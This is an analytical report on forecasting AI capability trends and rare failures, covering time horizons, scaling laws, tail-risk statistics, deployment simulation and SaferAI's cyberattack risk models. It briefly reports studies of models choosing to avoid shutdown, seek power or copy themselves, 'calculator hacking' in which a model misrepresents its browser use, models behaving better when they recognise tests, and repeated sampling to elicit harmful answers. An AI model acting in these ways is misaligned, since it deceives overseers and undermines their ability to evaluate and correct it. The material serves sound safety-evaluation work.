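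GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the three projections. OpenAI released it in September 2026, about 280 days after Claude Opus 4.5, when the trends would give horizons of about 14, 24 and 48 hours. METR published new results in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be closest to the fastest projection. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed its tasks again and "about a working week" is imprecise, but the trend since 2019 looks too slow.

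### How the UK's cyber trend changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and it uses the stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly threefold growth per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

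The February estimate of the doubling time had looked stable. When AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, which come from different tasks. These checks showed that no single model had produced the trend, but they couldn't establish whether later models would follow it. Within a few months, two new models had departed from it.

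Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but that no large jump had occurred. Cyber capabilities did break from the trend in early 2026.

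### When models can do the hardest tasks

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used from January 2026. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other times were estimates.

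Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks and the test suite has no tasks much longer than that. With b = 2 in the logistic formula, the 50% horizon is 24 hours. With b = 1, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is 72 hours. Both curves give 90% at eight hours, and only results on longer tasks could distinguish them.

This had become a practical problem before METR issued its warning in May. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. The data were too noisy to show whether progress had sped up sharply, though the 12-hour point on the chart would have suggested that it had to anyone who saw only that.

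AISI had the same difficulty with a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. AISI also runs two longer exercises, in which a model starts with access to a small, undefended company network and must carry out an attack of many steps. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This confirms that hacking ability was still growing after the suite had stopped measuring it well, though two exercises are too few to give a doubling time.

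*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, extends the scale. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Growth was still exponential on some of the tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, however, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer scale is an improvement, but many of its human times are estimates because few people can spend weeks on a test task.

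### Training loss and particular skills

Developers can predict one quantity much better than any test score: the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Formulas called scaling laws describe how it falls as developers use larger models and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, fitted one of the best known:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/M^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the model's number of parameters (adjustable values), M is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Making a model ten times larger cuts the middle term by slightly more than half. E never shrinks, because no model can predict text perfectly.

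A developer who can predict a future model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) illustrates this with versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Loss fell smoothly across the same range of sizes. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and so little of that text is arithmetic that a large change in that one skill hardly affects the average.

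Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is p^10. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers shows a sudden leap, while one that gives partial credit shows steady improvement.

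Much of that dispute is now settled, since few people deny that scoring matters. But an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one for an assessor to use. An attack on a computer network may fail if any step fails, so the harm can appear suddenly even if AI systems improve gradually at each step. Partial scores can give early warning if someone has chosen the right steps to measure before the harm appears.

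Later research has not found a general way to predict skills from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern completely. By contrast, Krajewski and colleagues (2025), at Apple, predicted accuracy on several common tests directly from the training budget, but they kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed and used models of up to 17 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The two findings are compatible if prediction works under steady conditions and fails when developers change their methods, as they often do.

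AI systems can become much more capable with little change in loss. In late 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, which is another way to express loss, and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Over those years, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to roughly 6 hours. Most of that gain must have come from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. Differences in how models divide up text may distort the comparison, but hardly enough to hide a ninetyfold increase. A forecast made in 2023 from perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this increase.

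### What could slow the trend

So far, exponential growth in results has required exponential growth in inputs, several of which have limits. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Sevilla and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Epoch AI, thought training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest limit.

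Money is also a limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents per day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in one month. If that growth continued for another year, each researcher would use about $780,000 worth per day. Spending will not follow that curve, even though its first few points looked reasonable.

These limits showed little sign of slowing progress in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's perplexity figures began improving again with GPT-5.3 after the long flat period. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot check how thorough it was.

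Developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and several other developers supported him, although US President Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Past data on time horizons can't be used to predict whether an agreement to slow down would hold.

Past data also cannot show where a limit would take effect. Growth that eventually levels off follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks exponential, so an exponential can fit the data well whether the ceiling is near or far away. METR declined to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because it had seen no slowing, and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

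### What could speed it up

Growth could instead accelerate if AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI, because each better system would help produce the next one sooner. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 26 months instead of 40. This pattern can't continue forever, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. But the first three doublings would take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference too small to detect given the error in today's measurements. This feedback could therefore be well under way before the trend line showed it clearly.

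The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal test results and interviews with staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, and found that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

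The faster rise in test scores is fairly well supported, since even the bottom of the interval is above 1. The share due to AI is much less certain because it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR also reports that staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If staff were that much more productive in all research work, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

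Measuring how AI affects programmers' speed has become harder. METR's earlier randomized trial found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers. In a follow-up, some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they did not want to do the work without AI, so METR (2026) judged the method unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger than it had measured.

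Outsiders cannot check much of the Anthropic assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could help competitors go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The result deserves more weight than a developer's own claim but less than a finding other researchers can reproduce.

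Whether the acceleration is visible elsewhere depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The change looks smaller at OpenAI. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind its newest models.

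Anthropic's figures have other possible explanations. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute does not fully address their finding, because companies also spend money on experiments, staff and running AI agents.

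A small test of AI research ability gave modest results. METR had six models try to shorten the training time of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a very uncertain estimate that people need about $2,500 worth of work to cut the time by 1%. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut it by about 1% and 1.5%. The six did not include Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR thinks caused much of the speed-up at Anthropic.

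The evidence makes it unsafe to assume a constant doubling time but does not provide a better formula. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk is reached when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A one-time doubling of speed would shorten D in the projection formula and leave the rest unchanged. If each speedup led to further speedups, the formula itself would be wrong. A single year of data is not enough to tell these cases apart.

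### Checks on a trend forecast

A simple way to test a trend is to hide the most recent results, forecast them from the rest, and compare. In early 2025 METR's published trend was a doubling every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 60 minutes in the January 2026 table. Extending that trend by nine months gives about 145 minutes for November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and even the low end of its interval was 170. This test would have shown that the long-run trend was already too slow, and by roughly what factor. The margin of error on the next forecast should allow for a miss at least that large.

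Varying the window is just as easy, and forecasters should publish the results for all reasonable windows and explain why they prefer one. The leave-one-out test that AISI used is also useful, but it changes the data so little that it will usually make a forecast look steadier than it is.

Changing the measure can alter the conclusion more than either of these. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and fitting METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and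 a half. Both calculations are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Staff may also have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the same company's data. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, an example of the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and real use. The 50% trend, or one for an even lower success rate, is more relevant to harms that need only one success in many attempts, such as a break-in. The 80% trend is more relevant to harms that depend on long, reliable work without supervision, and it has been much slower in OpenAI's data.

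Last, an assessor can ask what drives the trend and what else we would expect to see if that explanation is right. If reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers explains most of the recent growth, models should improve fastest on tasks a computer can check and more slowly on tasks people have to judge. METR's November results fit this pattern. So an assessor has better grounds for extending the trend to hacking, where a program can verify that an attack worked, than to setting the direction of a research programme. If models start to produce evaluations that METR's staff find useful, that would be a reason to extend the trend further.

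## Estimating rare failures from limited tests

Extending a capability trend means predicting systems that nobody has built yet. Testers can query a finished model directly, but they can still miss its rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions per day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but at a million queries per day it would happen about ten times daily.

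### The rule of three

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that fails each test with probability p passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a model with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than about 5% of the time.

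For 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so a service with one million queries per day could have up to 3,000 failures daily. It could also have none, since a clean test gives a lower bound of zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The 3,000 figure is the top of a range, though people sometimes mistake it for a forecast. Lowering the bound to one failure per day would take three million clean tests.

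Drug-safety regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For AI, the equivalent question is how reliably the grader, usually another model, detects bad answers. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

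Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would get a clean result by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
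|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless, since 299 tests have a 95% chance of catching a harm that occurs in 1% of answers. For rarer harms, a clean result should hardly change an assessor's beliefs. If the assessor starts out thinking that failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, 520 clean tests lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Readers often lack the counts to do this calculation themselves. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

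### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only one fact about each test, whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also measure how close it came. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a particular query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest values as follows:

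1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one specific bad answer.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
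4. For n real queries, find the score that only one query in n should exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))), which is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this kind of plot. They chose it by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, and they support this assumption with data but do not prove it.

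Here is an example with invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest query has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here one third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460. The riskiest of 100,000 would be at about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million at about 1 in 15. Testers who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

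A service can also fail often even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, on dangerous instructions, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of ten chemical and nine biological topics. They then measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a specific harmful answer or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting total risk. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ones. The table converts their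 average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples.

| Forecast | Typical error, fit to the riskiest queries | Typical error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 47-fold, so the forecasts outside that range missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that the misses made little practical difference at the volumes tested. Mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion would matter more for a service that handles billions of queries.

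The method was more accurate in a smaller experiment that was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the relevant keyword. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, although they forecast only up to 10,000 queries. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, and the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

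Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business might write for a sales or medical assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

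No experiment extended the line by more than a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking it at that scale would have been too expensive.

### Cheaper estimates and persistent attackers

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more readily, then weights each answer to correct for the change. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method requires access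 to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a single answer per query can be misleading. When they took only the most likely response from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, without changing its meaning, also raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

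They then forecast the worst cases among reworded requests they had set aside, with good results. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so many of the requests they set aside were probably variants of ones they had already measured, whereas new users would ask about new things.

An attacker can also try the same request repeatedly, and the average failure rate doesn't show how well that will work. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of requests. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every request, while the second always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on about 63% of requests with the first model but still only 1% with the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of attempts to estimate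 how failure probabilities vary between requests, then predicts the success rate after many attempts. It found that some models that looked robust in standard tests became much less so under repeated attempts.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The strongest test of such methods is to forecast failure rates before a release and count the failures afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came close to this at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but had updated their method after the model's release. For three earlier models, they made the forecasts in retrospect. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted instances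 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and in real conversations with the released model.

For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The simulation was less successful at forecasting the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, partly because many rates barely changed.

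The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

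Simulation on this scale can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

### When the assumptions fail

All these estimates assume that real queries resemble the test queries. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another three times as closely as they resembled real use. The comparison used queries from ordinary users because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Even a representative sample goes out of date when new kinds of users arrive or the model gains new tools. At OpenAI, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Developers can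 detect a shift in use by comparing the topics, languages and tools in recent queries with those in the test set.

The rule of three also requires independent tests, but benchmark writers often produce families of prompts that are versions of one another. Kaur gives a standard correction: the effective number of tests is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of tests, m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

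Failures in use can be connected too. One user may publish a prompt that causes a failure and thousands may copy it, or agents may act together, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. If a service averages 100 independent failures per day, nearly every day should have between 80 and 120. Weeks with few failures followed by a day with 1,000 would show that the failures share a cause. So would many failures with similar wording or from linked accounts.

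Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a harmful answer gets through only if two filters both fail, and each filter has passed 1,000 tests. Multiplying the two 0.3% bounds on their failure rates gives 9 in a million, but this is wrong if the same disguised request can fool both filters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume the filters fail independently. It divides 3 by the total number of tests, here 2,000, which gives 1,500 in a million.

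Forecasts from the riskiest queries also assume that the line fitted to ten test queries continues at much higher volumes. It may not if real use includes a small group of queries that work differently, such as a new technique for getting around refusals. Developers can check this by sampling repeated answers to the riskiest real queries and comparing the queries' elicitation probabilities with the line as use grows. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, which would also let developers update the forecast before a failure becomes common.

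Finally, these estimates assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. That can fail if developers change a model's standing instructions after release, or test it with tools that work differently from the real ones. Some models also recognize tests and behave better in them, which would make any of these estimates too low. Developers can check for a gap by running the same grader on test answers and real conversations, provided the grader can detect the failure in both. Williams and colleagues also had the released model answer again in its own recent conversations. Because the queries were the same, any large difference in the failure rate had to come from the test environment.

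### Failures without a definition

Each of these methods needs a rule for which answers count as failures, and the rule affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many incidents a model will cause by multiplying its failure rate by its expected number of queries. Its comparison of models, based on 9,000 answers from each, depended on whether only harmful answers counted as failures or whether gibberish and any answer that was not a refusal also counted.

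The rate of a failure can't be estimated until someone has defined it and built a grader to detect it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI began tracking it only after someone noticed it. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But that search doesn't estimate rates, and they tested it on only one fairly common behaviour. Statistical methods can sometimes put an upper bound on the total probability of unseen kinds of failure, as in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). A forecast for dangerous chemical instructions, however, gives no information about these unseen failures.

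## Modelling the steps from capability to harm

Failure rates and capability scores do not show how much harm a model will cause, because the harm also depends on what people do with the model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output, and note that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at the scores.

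A risk model is an explicit chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate for each step. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which set out the steps and how they connect, and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. Without a scenario, people tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure. Developers also need the estimates to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile.

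### Expected harm as a product

For harms that people cause deliberately, the usual chain has four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

AI could change any of the four factors. It could enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill, give each attacker time for more attempts, make each attempt more likely to work, or let attackers reach richer victims. Because the factors multiply, modest changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raises each factor by 50%, expected harm becomes about five times as large. Modellers estimate the harm AI adds by calculating expected harm with and without AI and taking the difference.

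An attack's probability of success often depends on a chain of steps too, any of which may fail. AI's effect then depends on which steps it helps with. Suppose a plan has two steps, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 5% of the time, so the whole plan works 4% of the time. If AI made the first step certain to work, the plan's chance of success would rise only to 5%, while making the second step certain would raise it to 80%.

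### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

The most detailed public models of this kind come from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each covering one combination of attacker, target and method. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past and that AI could noticeably help with, and dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing weapons designs. Within each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger targets. All nine models measure harm in dollars, so they leave out deaths and psychological harm.

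Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories. They kept a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts then estimated the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker had succeeded at the one before. This assumption matters because a firm with weak defences at one step often has weak defences at the next, so multiplying average chances estimated separately for each step would make the whole attack look too difficult.

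The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, mostly from data collected before criminals used AI widely. They then used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, experts looked at a task and estimated the factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this method for a single probability.

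To complete one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

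### Ransomware against small firms

The human experts worked on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scenario covers criminal teams of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, and who steal the data as well as locking it. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
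| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The most likely estimates for the individual steps give each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. With damage rounded to $0.8 million, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million per year worldwide.

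Several of these inputs come from multiplying rougher guesses. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminals and gangs that use other people's ransomware, and assumed that about 200 were teams of the right size. They then multiplied 200 by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both steal and lock data (40%), and get in through a software flaw (29%). This gave about 9, which they rounded to 10. They changed those shares to get the low estimate of 1 and the high estimate of 40.

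They also compared the model with outside data. The model implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms per year. If all ransomware criminals earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the ransom estimates, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up about four fifths of the damage in the model.

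Multiplying the most likely values ignores the ranges around them. To include those ranges, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times by computer. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. A very coarse version, simple enough to do by hand, gives the low, most likely and high values in the table probabilities of one fifth, three fifths and one fifth. It keeps the chance of success at 6.4% and assumes that ransoms and recovery costs rise and fall together.

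That leaves 27 combinations. The median loss is still about $100 million, but the mean is about $200 million, and the loss has roughly a 90% chance of falling between $9 million and $450 million. The mean is higher because the ranges are lopsided. For example, the true number of groups could be 30 above the estimate of 10, but at most 10 below it.

### What AI adds in the models

For this scenario, Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' detailed AI-assisted values. "Late-2025 AI" means the best systems available when they ran the models. The last column describes a system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Brackets show the 5th and 95th percentiles.

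| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of locking the data, after the earlier steps | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–1.5 million) | $700,000 ($280,000–1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000–1.5 million) |

Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives a late-2025 success rate of about 11%, compared with 6.4% without AI. If each group still makes 200 attempts per year, expected losses rise from about $102 million to about $240 million. These figures are rough, because multiplying the most likely values of lopsided ranges does not give a proper average.

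The answer depends heavily on who supplies the estimates. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups agreed closely about probabilities but disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers, which have no natural upper limit.

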